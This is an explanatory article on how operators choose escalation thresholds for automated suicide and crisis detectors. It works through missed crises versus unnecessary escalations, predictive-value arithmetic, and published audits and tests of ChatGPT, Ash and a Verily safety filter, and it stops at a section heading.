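# Setting escalation thresholds in automated crisis detection: missed crises and unnecessary interventions

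## What an automated crisis detector does and where its threshold sits

Automated crisis detection uses software to find people who may be at risk of suicide, or in some other acute danger, from what they write or from records about them. The software, called a crisis detector, gives each case a score. Its operator sets an escalation threshold, and any case that scores at or above it triggers an escalation, which is a response beyond the ordinary one. Escalations range from showing a helpline number on the screen to sending police to the person's home. A threshold that is too high leaves people in crisis without the response (missed crises), and one that is too low sends the response to people who were not in crisis (unnecessary escalations). Real detectors do not separate the two groups perfectly, so any workable threshold produces some of both errors.

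What a detector scores depends on the kind of organisation running it. Chatbot companies score messages and whole conversations. Social platforms score posts, comments and live video. Schools buy software that scans what pupils type in school accounts, including documents, emails and searches. Health systems mostly use medical records to score patients on their history of diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier suicide attempts. Crisis lines, where a large share of the people who make contact are already in distress, use scores to decide whom a counsellor should answer first.

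### One message through the system

An adult might type to a chatbot, "I can't do this anymore. I just want it to be over." The writer may be suicidal, or may be in the last week of a thesis, going through a divorce, or trying out a line for a short story.

The operator's software first assembles the text to score, which could be that message alone, the conversation so far, or material from earlier conversations as well. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The company therefore introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. In its internal tests on simulated high-risk cases, safe responses about suicide and self-harm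 improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Those tests graded ChatGPT's replies, so they do not directly measure how well any detector scores a message, but they suggest that a single message leaves out a lot of relevant context.

A classifier, a model built to sort text into categories, then gives the text a score. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and this message scores 46, the classifier ranks it above a message that scores 40 and below one that scores 50. The score means a 46% chance of a crisis only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 46 of every 100 cases scoring 46 turn out to be crises.

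The detector then compares the score with the threshold. Two invented settings show the effect: a low setting, with the threshold at 30, and a high setting, with the threshold at 60. The message triggers an escalation at the low setting, but at the high setting the writer gets only an ordinary reply. The model gives the message the same score in both cases, so the outcome differs only because somebody chose a different threshold.

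The choice of threshold is separate from the quality of the model, which depends on how well its scores separate crisis cases from the rest. Better training examples or more context might lower the thesis writer's score and raise the suicidal writer's, which would reduce errors at most thresholds, but the operator would still have to choose a threshold. Moving the threshold does not improve the separation. The two are easy to confuse in practice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that a related classifier, which blocks unsafe output, usually failed to block content because it underestimated the severity. The company said it was tuning the thresholds. This can work, but it leaves the scores uncorrected, and a lower threshold also catches every harmless text with the same score.

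### The responses, in order of force

What follows a flag varies a great deal. From the mildest to the most forceful, the usual responses are:

1. a changed reply, in which the chatbot becomes more careful, tries to calm the situation and withholds dangerous detail;
2. a helpline message, such as a banner with a number to call or text;
3. human review, in which a member of staff looks at the case;
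4. a notice to a parent, or to a contact whom the person chose in advance;
5. a welfare check, a visit by police or other responders to see whether the person is safe.

These responses are ordered by who learns about the person's situation and how much control the person keeps. Nobody else needs to know about a changed reply or a banner, and the person can ignore either one. Human review lets a stranger see something private. A notice involves a relative or friend. A welfare check may bring armed officers whom the person never agreed to see, and their visit can itself cause harm.

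When the response is mild, an operator can flag a wide range of conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with crisis resources. It flags possible suicidal ideation (a passive wish to be dead or active thoughts of killing oneself) and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else. The banner leads to helplines in the user's region, and Anthropic's help page also lists a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up. A novelist who sees this banner loses a few seconds. If the same flags sent police to the novelist's home, the policy would be indefensible, so a detector that triggers several responses needs a separate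 threshold for each.

Further up the list, operators tend to put a person between the score and the outcome. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such an arrangement for adults, in which a user nominates one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact, with suggestions for starting a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, and the company aims to complete the review in under an hour. The contact receives a short message only if the reviewers also find that the conversation may indicate a serious concern. The message gives the general reason and includes no chat text. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, adds that a conversation goes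 to reviewers only if the user has received the notice, and that the feature is not an emergency service. A case must in effect pass two thresholds, a software setting and a reviewer's judgement.

The feature also works only for people who have switched it on, so it is unavailable at any threshold to a user with no contact on file. NPR (2026) found that a producer who opened a new ChatGPT account saw no mention of the feature during set-up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

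OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy, although it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. However, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman told The Guardian that calling the authorities could be reasonable when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. At that point the company had released no written policy, and the threshold for such a call was among the open questions.

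A flag can also fail to produce a response for reasons unrelated to the threshold. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, an American media watchdog, published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a version that can alert parents who link their accounts to a child's. *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* (Raj) reports that no alert reached the parent accounts within an hour in those tests, and that several weeks of broader testing produced four alerts, some of them hours or days after the first disclosure.

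OpenAI disputed the method, saying that alerts become available only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The institute replied, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, that some of its accounts had passed that point and still produced no timely alert. If so, the linking delay cannot fully explain the lack of timely alerts. But outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold was too high, the score too low or the review too slow, because each would have the same effect for a parent.

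### The four outcomes and how to measure them

Each case the detector scores is either a crisis or not, and its score is either above or below the threshold, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for 1,000 hypothetical people, 50 of whom are in crisis, with the detector at its low setting.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of 30 or more** | 45 (true positives) | 95 (unnecessary escalations, or false positives) | 140 |
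| **Score below 30** | 5 (missed crises, or false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

*Prevalence* is the share of people scored who are actually in crisis, which here is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. It does not depend on the detector.

*Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real crises that the detector flags: 45 of 50, or 90%.

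*Specificity* is the share of people not in crisis whom the detector leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%.

*Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged people who really are in crisis: 45 of 140, or about 32%.

Readers often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, but the two differ widely in this table. Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the detector finds, here nine in ten, and it is the figure a parent needs when asking whether the software would notice a child in danger. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in crisis. It is only about one in three here, so a reviewer who opens a flagged case will more often than not find that the person is not in crisis.

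Now raise the threshold from 30 to 60 and leave everything else alone.

| | Low setting (30) | High setting (60) |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 140 | 49 |
| Crises caught | 45 | 30 |
| Missed crises | 5 | 20 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 95 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 61% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 5% |

Compared with the low setting, the high setting spares 76 people an unnecessary escalation but misses 15 more people in crisis. Moving from the high setting to the low one therefore adds about five unnecessary escalations for each additional crisis caught. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff readily if the escalation were a banner, but they might well not if it were a police visit.

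Raising the threshold never adds anyone to the flagged group, so sensitivity can only fall or stay the same, and specificity can only rise or stay the same. Positive predictive value usually rises too, but not always. If the highest scores belonged to people who were only pasting in song lyrics about death, a higher threshold would leave a flagged group made up mostly of those people. At the extremes, the measures stop being informative. A threshold of 0, for example, flags all 1,000 people, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a positive predictive value equal to the prevalence, 5%.

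A better model might catch 40 of the 50 crises instead of the present 30, with the same 19 unnecessary escalations. Somebody would still have to decide whether ten missed crises were too many, and how many more unnecessary escalations to accept in order to catch some of them.

OpenAI has acknowledged the same trade-off in its own system. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it defines precision and recall and writes, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

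All of these measures also depend on which response counts as an escalation. Common Sense Media's tests included 201 prompts that clinical experts had judged to need crisis resources. Raj reports that after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, 74% of the replies offered some medical resource, but only 23% named a crisis hotline, down from 33% before the launch. The system therefore missed about a quarter of these cases if any medical resource counts as an escalation, and about three quarters if only a hotline does. These were test prompts, not messages from real people in crisis, so neither figure is the sensitivity of ChatGPT in ordinary use.

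### How common crisis conversations are

The prevalence on general-purpose chatbots is far lower than the invented 5%, which was chosen to give round numbers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week, or one or two in a thousand, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

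The 0.15% figure counts only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The other percentage counts messages, including those with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who only hints at a wish to be dead could add to the message figure but not the user figure, so 0.15% probably understates the share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking.

No newer estimate seems to have replaced these. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million in February but gave no new prevalence figure. If the October share still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. In September 2026, NPR still used the October data to estimate more than a million. OpenAI's first report on teenage use appeared on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times's account of it covers time spent and responses to break reminders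 but gives no estimate of how many teenagers discuss suicide.

OpenAI calls the October figures its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially, because with events this rare even small differences in measurement affect the result. In the worked example, for instance, an operator who estimated prevalence by counting flags would get 14% at the low setting and 4.9% at the high one. The second figure almost matches the true 5%, yet 19 of the 49 people flagged are not in crisis and 20 people who are in crisis are missed. OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its method with its estimates, so outsiders cannot correct for such errors. The figures also depend on the company's written guides to what counts as a sign of suicidal planning or intent. Revising those guides would change the estimated prevalence, and any sensitivity measured against them, even if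 the threshold stayed the same.

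## Deciding what counts as a missed crisis, and counting the misses

An operator must decide who was in crisis before counting missed crises. There are at least five targets to choose from, ranging from a wish to be dead to a death by suicide, and each gives a different list of people the detector should have caught. The same software at the same threshold can therefore have a low miss rate against one target and a high one against another.

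### Choosing the target

| Target | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ideation | A wish to be dead, without thoughts of acting on it | Hard to tell from exhaustion or a figure of speech |
| Active ideation | Thoughts of killing oneself, with or without a plan | Puts a fleeting thought and a settled intention in one group |
| Plan | Active ideation with some idea of how or when | Leaves out people who act on impulse or keep the plan to themselves |
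| Attempt | An act meant to end one's own life | The operator often never hears of it |
| Death | Death by suicide | Very rare among the people scored, and often invisible to the operator |

The message in the opening example, "I just want it to be over", would count as passive ideation if the writer meant it literally. Failing to flag it would then be a miss for a detector built to find any suicidal thinking, but not for one built to find plans. Looking for any suicidal thinking is appropriate when the response is mild, such as a banner, but a welfare check should require something much closer to a plan.

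The choice of target can greatly change the reported results. Suppose that the 50 people in crisis in the worked example all have active ideation, and that 10 of them also have a plan. The high setting catches 30 of the 50, and those 30 might include 9 of the 10 with plans. An operator whose target is active ideation would report a sensitivity of 60%, and one whose target is plans would report 90%. The second operator's positive predictive value would be lower, at 18% rather than 61%, because 40 of the 49 flagged people have no plan.

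The hotline figures for ChatGPT for Teens also combine prompts on several topics. Common Sense Media's report on those tests, *ChatGPT for Teens*, breaks down the 201 prompts by topic. They covered depression, mania, psychosis, eating disorders and substance use as well as suicide and self-harm. After the launch, 23% of all replies named a hotline, which greatly understates the rate for suicide and self-harm prompts. Of the replies to those prompts, 77% named a hotline (down from 88% before the launch) and 88% offered some resource. No reply about an eating disorder named a hotline, but 83% offered some resource, and a doctor may be the better referral there.

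A crisis detector exists to prevent suicide attempts and deaths, so these seem like the natural outcomes to count. A health system can sometimes match its scores to later hospital and death records, but a chatbot company usually doesn't learn what happened to a user who stopped writing.

Developers therefore often train detectors on clinicians' judgments instead. Clinicians read example texts and mark which ones show a crisis, and training adjusts the model until its scores match those marks as closely as possible. The resulting detector predicts what a clinician would conclude from a text. If its scores are calibrated, a score of 46 means that clinicians would mark about 46 of every 100 such messages as crises. The number of those 100 writers who will attempt suicide could be far lower.

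A detector scored against a clinician's labels is tested on whether it matches the clinician's reading of a conversation, not on whether it predicts what happens to the person afterwards. If a woman writes that she wants to die, a clinician would mark the conversation as a crisis, even if she never harms herself. The clinician would mark a man's request for help with a spreadsheet as ordinary, even if he dies by suicide that night. A detector that agreed with the clinician would be scored as correct in both cases.

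People like him may be common. In his essay *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. Insel is summarizing the field, not reporting a new finding. Someone who discloses nothing, perhaps out of fear of what an intervention would bring, leaves no text for a rater to mark. They are counted as true negatives, so no text-based count of misses includes them.

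Still, a good argument for using clinicians' ratings is that a person who writes about a plan needs help that evening, whether or not they would have acted on it. A detector aimed only at deaths would treat most such people as false alarms. But a company that reports 95% sensitivity against clinicians' ratings has measured how often its software agrees with clinicians about people who disclosed something, not how many deaths the software could prevent.

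### How far raters disagree

Clinicians sometimes rate the same text differently. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental-health conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which the company described as "fair" reliability. If half of the replies had been bad, two raters marking at random would have agreed about 50% of the time, so the clinicians were well above chance but far from unanimous. However, they were judging whether a reply was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, so these percentages do not measure how much clinicians would disagree about who needs an escalation.

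Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, used mostly AI models to judge directly whether chatbot turns involved a crisis. Three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were given identical instructions and the same 3,000 turns from scripted conversations. Anthropic's model flagged 16.2% of the turns as involving a crisis, Google's 12.0% and OpenAI's 10.7%.

Keeman and Keeman nevertheless call this the one safety-critical measure on which their judges reliably agree. The three judges split on only 204 turns, or 6.8%, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The percentage is low partly because most turns contained no sign of a crisis and were easy to agree about. The published rates imply that about 485 to 525 turns were flagged by at least one judge, and the judges split on roughly four in ten of those.

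Disagreement on that scale can change a detector's apparent miss rate. If an operator treated the Anthropic model's labels as correct, OpenAI's model would have missed at least a third of the crises. Using the OpenAI model's labels instead would turn those misses into false alarms by the Anthropic model, which would have at least 165.

A human rater does not settle the matter. A psychologist who worked for Keeman and Keeman's company, and had helped design the rating scheme, assessed 173 of the turns and flagged 12. Anthropic's model flagged 25 of the same turns, including 10 of his 12. Judged against his ratings, the model had a sensitivity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 40%, but if the model was right, he missed 15 of 25 crises. Keeman and Keeman caution that a single rater is not ground truth. They also argue that over-flagging is the safe direction for a screen because a reviewer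 only has to take a second look, which is true when a flag leads to nothing beyond that review.

An operator can reduce the problem by writing a definition that includes borderline examples, having two raters work independently, and having a third settle their disagreements. It can also publish the raters' rate of agreement next to the miss rate. Common Sense Media had at least three experts score the quality of each reply but did not calculate how often they agreed.

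### Why misses stay hidden

Reviewers usually discover unnecessary escalations when they open a flagged case and find, for example, that the user was writing a novel. A missed crisis produces no flag, and staff normally read only flagged cases, so nobody sees it. An operator who calculated sensitivity from flagged cases alone would always get 100%.

Finding misses by reading unflagged cases at random is slow. In the worked example, the low setting leaves 860 people unflagged, of whom five are in crisis, so a reviewer would read an average of 172 files for each miss. If prevalence were 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the reviewer would read about 6,000 files per miss.

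Another method takes less of clinicians' time. A second, more sensitive screen is run over the same cases, and clinicians read only those that it flags and the detector did not, where misses are likely. This screen can be too slow for live use, or raise too many false alarms, because only the clinicians see its flags. But both screens may miss the same cases. If both were trained on plainly worded messages, a teenager who hints at suicide in slang could get past both, and the audit would not count the miss.

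A random sample of cases below the threshold avoids that danger because no software chooses them. Operators can sample more cases with scores just under the threshold, where misses are most likely, as long as they also sample the lowest scores and correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of misses.

When clinicians read a random sample of unflagged cases, they often find no missed crises. The rule of three then gives an approximate upper 95% bound on the share of crises among all unflagged cases. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding no crises in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. If clinicians find no crises in 300 cases, the share could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

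The low setting would satisfy a bound of 1% while missing one crisis in ten, because its five misses are only 0.6% of the 860 unflagged people. In a large population with the same proportions, a random sample of 300 unflagged people would contain no misses about one time in six. The rule limits misses per case read, whereas sensitivity depends on misses per crisis. At a prevalence of 1% or less, the miss rate per crisis can be a hundred times the miss rate per case.

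### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Ash, a mental-health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give a helpline number in its reply, and a separate classifier that reads the user's text can display a banner with crisis resources. In the audit, the researchers looked for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberate self-harm without an intent to die.

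The team randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge, a language model instructed to look for the target, assessed each conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not flagged, two psychologists read it and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on 97% of cases. For the September conversations, the team sent a case to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four assessments. This produced more false positives than the psychologists could review in time, so the team required at least three flags for the December conversations.

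| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians, so missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

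The headline failure rate is 3 of 800, or 0.38%, counting only conversations in which neither safeguard supplied crisis resources. All three involved self-harm rather than suicide, so the audit would have confirmed no failures if it had targeted suicide alone. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. Another promised to contact someone but received no hotline number. The third had received resources a week earlier, but the chatbot didn't offer any while talking the user through an urge to self-harm.

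The denominator is harder to defend. Stamatis and colleagues' methods section defines the failure rate as a share of the conversations that clinicians confirmed, but the 800 in the denominator include 264 that clinicians read and rejected, and 456 that no clinician read at this stage because the classifier had already flagged them. Removing the 264 leaves 536, and 3 of 536 is 0.56%. That is still low, but it assumes that all 456 flags were correct.

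Anyone setting the classifier's threshold needs to know how often the classifier failed, whatever the chatbot did next. It missed 80 of the 536 confirmed cases (15%). In 77 of those 80, the chatbot's reply provided crisis resources anyway. That makes up for a miss when the escalation is a helpline number, but if the classifier's job had been to alert a reviewer or a parent, all 80 would have been missed crises.

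The classifier probably missed more than 15% of the real cases. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the judge or the classifier had rated them, and found six real cases. That rate of 1% implies about 200 real cases in the full 20,000 rather than 536, and the 80 misses would then be 40% of the total. An estimate based on six cases is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 430 real cases. Even 430 is below 536, so some of the classifier's 456 flags were probably false, and 15% is best read as a minimum.

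All six users in crisis in the random sample received crisis resources. From this, Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of all conversations in which someone in crisis received none. The calculation is correct, but 0.50% of 20,000 conversations is 100, half of the estimated 200 real cases. With six successes out of six, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 54%, so the sample alone cannot rule out that nearly half of the users in crisis received no resources.

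The larger part of the audit makes such a bad result unlikely, provided that the AI judge caught most of the crises. But the evidence for the judge's sensitivity comes from the same six cases, all of which it flagged. Stamatis and colleagues allow for this by dividing their three failures by 54%, which gives at most about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the chatbot is no more likely to leave a crisis unanswered when the judge also overlooks it, but both could miss an obscurely worded message. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier did not react to messages written only in the code, although the chatbot understood them and gave crisis resources.

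The team also examined the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which the stricter December rule would have ignored. None was a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate in this group at 0.94%. This supports the stricter rule for finding users who received no resources. The classifier may still have missed crises in this group, because a crisis that the chatbot answered does not count as a failure.

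Insel found the audit reassuring and repeated 3 of 800 as its count of false negatives, but noted that the number the AI judge missed is unknown. The sample also excluded users who had not agreed to share data, and they may write about suicide differently. Still, the audit gives enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the rates, and it found misses that a review of flagged cases alone would not have revealed.

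### Tests from outside

Outsiders who cannot see an operator's data can test the system with scripted messages from invented users. Because they write the scripts, they know which ones contain a crisis and do not have to search for misses. But the scripts may not resemble what real people write, and they cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of message is.

In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) ran four AI models from that year through 17 scripted conversations with people caring for relatives, once per model. The models scored between 11.8% and 44.8% for safety, and Madad, whose company makes an AI product for carers, concluded that they missed 55% to 88% of crisis signals. The scores do not support such a precise conclusion. An AI judge awarded points for the quality of the reply as well as for recognising the crisis, and a violation elsewhere in the conversation, such as giving medical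 advice, reduced every score for that scenario to zero, so a model could recognise a crisis and still get no points. No human had checked the judge's marks, and with only 17 scenarios, one scenario can shift a model's score by almost six percentage points.

Comparing explicit statements with hints is more useful, since the same scoring applied to both. Models averaged 36.9% on explicit statements such as "I want to die" and 13.8% on hints such as not knowing "how much longer", and every model did worse on the hints. In tests with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, Common Sense Media (2025) also found that leading chatbots had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still failed to recognise other mental-health conditions in young people. A test set of blunt statements will probably overstate a detector's sensitivity.

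The test of parental alerts that Common Sense Media reported in October 2026 used explicit statements throughout. Its testers posed as four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who was self-harming and two who had eating disorders. The new accounts that never produced an alert were all free and had no chat history.

The four alerts in the broader testing came from accounts with a long record of such prompts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to need crisis resources. It triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, an account that sent 450 prompts triggered two more, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

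The three-hour linking delay that OpenAI raised is another possible explanation for the same contrast. During the delay, new accounts would produce no alerts however well the detector worked, while accounts in use for weeks would be long past it. The new accounts had both a shorter history and a more recent link, so the test cannot separate the two causes. OpenAI told Marketplace that tests finished before activation would not establish whether the notifications work as designed (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). The company also suggested that a technical issue may have delayed alerts, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. If so, parents would still not have received them on time.

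The institute behind the test replied that it had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That does not establish whether each newly linked pair of accounts was active. The institute has pointed out that some pairs had passed the three-hour mark, but its report does not give the number.

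That number matters because the reasoning behind the rule of three also applies when no alerts arrive. If 12 conversations on active accounts produced no alerts, the true alert rate for such conversations is unlikely to be above 22%. With only five active accounts, it could be as high as 45%. Even these bounds overstate how much the test shows, since the conversations shared four scripts and were not fully independent. A repeat could link the accounts a day in advance and compare new accounts with ones that have months of ordinary homework questions.

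Both sides have interests at stake. The Los Angeles Times reports that Common Sense Media sponsored the California law that will impose legal requirements on ChatGPT's parental alerts from July 2027, and that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute.

A table that records only whether an alert was sent would show an alert that came three days late as a crisis caught, even though the help might have come far too late. Operators therefore need to set a deadline for each response and count anything later as a miss.

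In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina allege a much longer delay. According to The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts*, they claim that their daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with Google's AI on a school laptop for months before the school told them. They also claim she often told the chatbot not to show hotlines, or presented her questions as research for a school project. Google said it was reviewing the claims and that its AI search features include the same hotline protections as ordinary search.

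No court has tested these allegations, and the reported claims do not explain how the school found out, so the delay cannot be attributed to any detector or threshold. The parents also allege that Google does not provide search histories for student accounts and that they cannot see the chatbot's replies. If so, they cannot establish whether the chatbot offered their daughter a helpline or when an alert should first have reached them.

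## Forecasting false alarms before launch

Before launch, an operator can estimate how many unnecessary escalations a detector will produce. This requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of crises among the people it will score. Published evaluations usually also report a positive predictive value, but it depends on how many crisis cases the evaluators included in their test and can be many times higher than the value after launch.

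### Calculating the predictive value

Suppose a detector scores *N* people, and a share *p* of them are in crisis. If its sensitivity is *Se*, it correctly flags *Se* × *p* × *N* people. The other (1 − *p*) × *N* people are not in crisis, and a detector with specificity *Sp* wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and *N* cancels out:

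PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

At the low setting in the earlier example, sensitivity and specificity were both 90% and prevalence was 5%, so the formula gives a predictive value of 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, as in the table. If prevalence is instead 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users, the same detector at the same threshold has a predictive value of only 1.3%, because there are far fewer crises to find.

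The same result can be written as a ratio of correct flags to false alarms:

correct flags / false alarms = *Se* / (1 − *Sp*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The term *Se* / (1 − *Sp*) is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag someone in crisis than someone who is not. At the low setting, it is 9. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 666 people are not in crisis for every person who is, so a ratio of 9 leaves about 74 false alarms per crisis caught. The ratio would have to reach 666 for half of all flags to be correct.

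### A safety filter and its test set

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter made by the health technology company Verily, where most of them work. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions. It decides whether a message shows any mental-health crisis, then sorts flagged messages into types such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse. For suicide, they reported a sensitivity of 0.967, a specificity of 0.978 and a positive predictive value of 0.875, so seven in eight messages that the filter labelled as suicidal were labelled correctly.

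Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages. Half were crisis messages, and the other half were about matters such as booking appointments, insurance bills and lab results. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. The two clinicians who labelled the set agreed almost perfectly (0.99 after correcting for chance), which suggests the set contained few borderline cases like the exhausted thesis writer.

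The suicide figures come from the filter's second stage, which processed only the 898 messages the first stage had flagged. About 14% of those concerned suicide, and all but seven of the 898 were real crises. At least 10 of the 17 false positives for suicide were therefore messages about a different crisis. The specificity of 0.978 mostly measures how well the filter separates suicide from other crises, such as abuse or psychosis, but an operator needs to know how often it flags people who are not in crisis. Over the full 1,800 messages, of which about 7% concerned suicide, sensitivity was a little lower, at 0.944, and specificity was 0.990.

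The first stage gives a better idea of what would happen to ordinary users. It wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless messages (0.8%). Nelson and colleagues then ran it on 794 messages on suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA safety dataset, again half of them crises. It wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages (14.1%), while sensitivity hardly changed. The filter rarely flagged insurance questions, but it flagged harmless messages near the subject of suicide much more often.

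Nelson and colleagues used both results to project predictive values at realistic prevalences. If 0.5% of messages were crises, 38% of flags would be correct at the specificity measured on their own test set, but only 3.4% at the specificity measured on NVIDIA's. They concluded that even the best models will produce many false alarms when crises are rare, and that this rules out fully automatic use.

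### The running example: one million weekly users

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in crisis. Its operator is choosing between two settings of one detector. The loose setting has the filter's published sensitivity of 0.967 and specificity of 0.978 for suicide. The strict setting has an invented sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.998.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
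|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 1,450 | 1,050 |
| Missed crises | 50 | 450 |
| False alarms | 21,967 | 1,997 |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% | 34.5% |

Applying these figures to users is a simplification, because Nelson and colleagues measured errors per message. The loose setting's 2.2% false-alarm rate also wasn't measured on ordinary traffic, but it is plausible for illustration because it falls between the first stage's rates of 0.8% and 14.1% on harmless messages.

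The predictive value has fallen from 87.5% to 6.2%, or about 15 false alarms for each crisis caught. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one catches 400 more people and adds 19,970 false alarms, about 50 for each extra person. Whether that is worth it depends on what the flag triggers. If every flag goes to a reviewer, the loose setting also gives reviewers nearly eight times as many cases to read.

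An operator rarely knows the prevalence exactly, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a range.

| Prevalence | PPV, loose setting | PPV, strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| 0.15% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.5% | 18.1% | 63.8% |
| 1% | 30.7% | 78.0% |
| 5% | 69.8% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 97.8% | 99.7% |

The number of false alarms barely changes over most of this range. At the loose setting, it is 21,989 per million users when prevalence is 0.05% and 20,900 when it is 5%, because almost everyone is outside the crisis group in both cases. An operator with a poor estimate of prevalence can therefore forecast false alarms fairly well if the estimate of specificity is accurate.

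The bottom row of the table explains many impressive results. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a model for emotional-support conversations that switches to crisis management when it detects high risk. The test included 938 high-risk samples, and the published rates imply about as many normal ones. The model had a precision of 96.36%, a recall of 80.70% and a false-positive rate of 3.05%. The paper claims that this precision effectively mitigates alert fatigue, the decline in people's attention after many false alerts. But among the million users in the running example, the same error rates would produce about 30,450 false alarms for 1,210 crises caught. Precision would fall to 3.8%, and a human supervisor would see roughly 25 false alerts for every real one.

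### Measuring specificity closely enough

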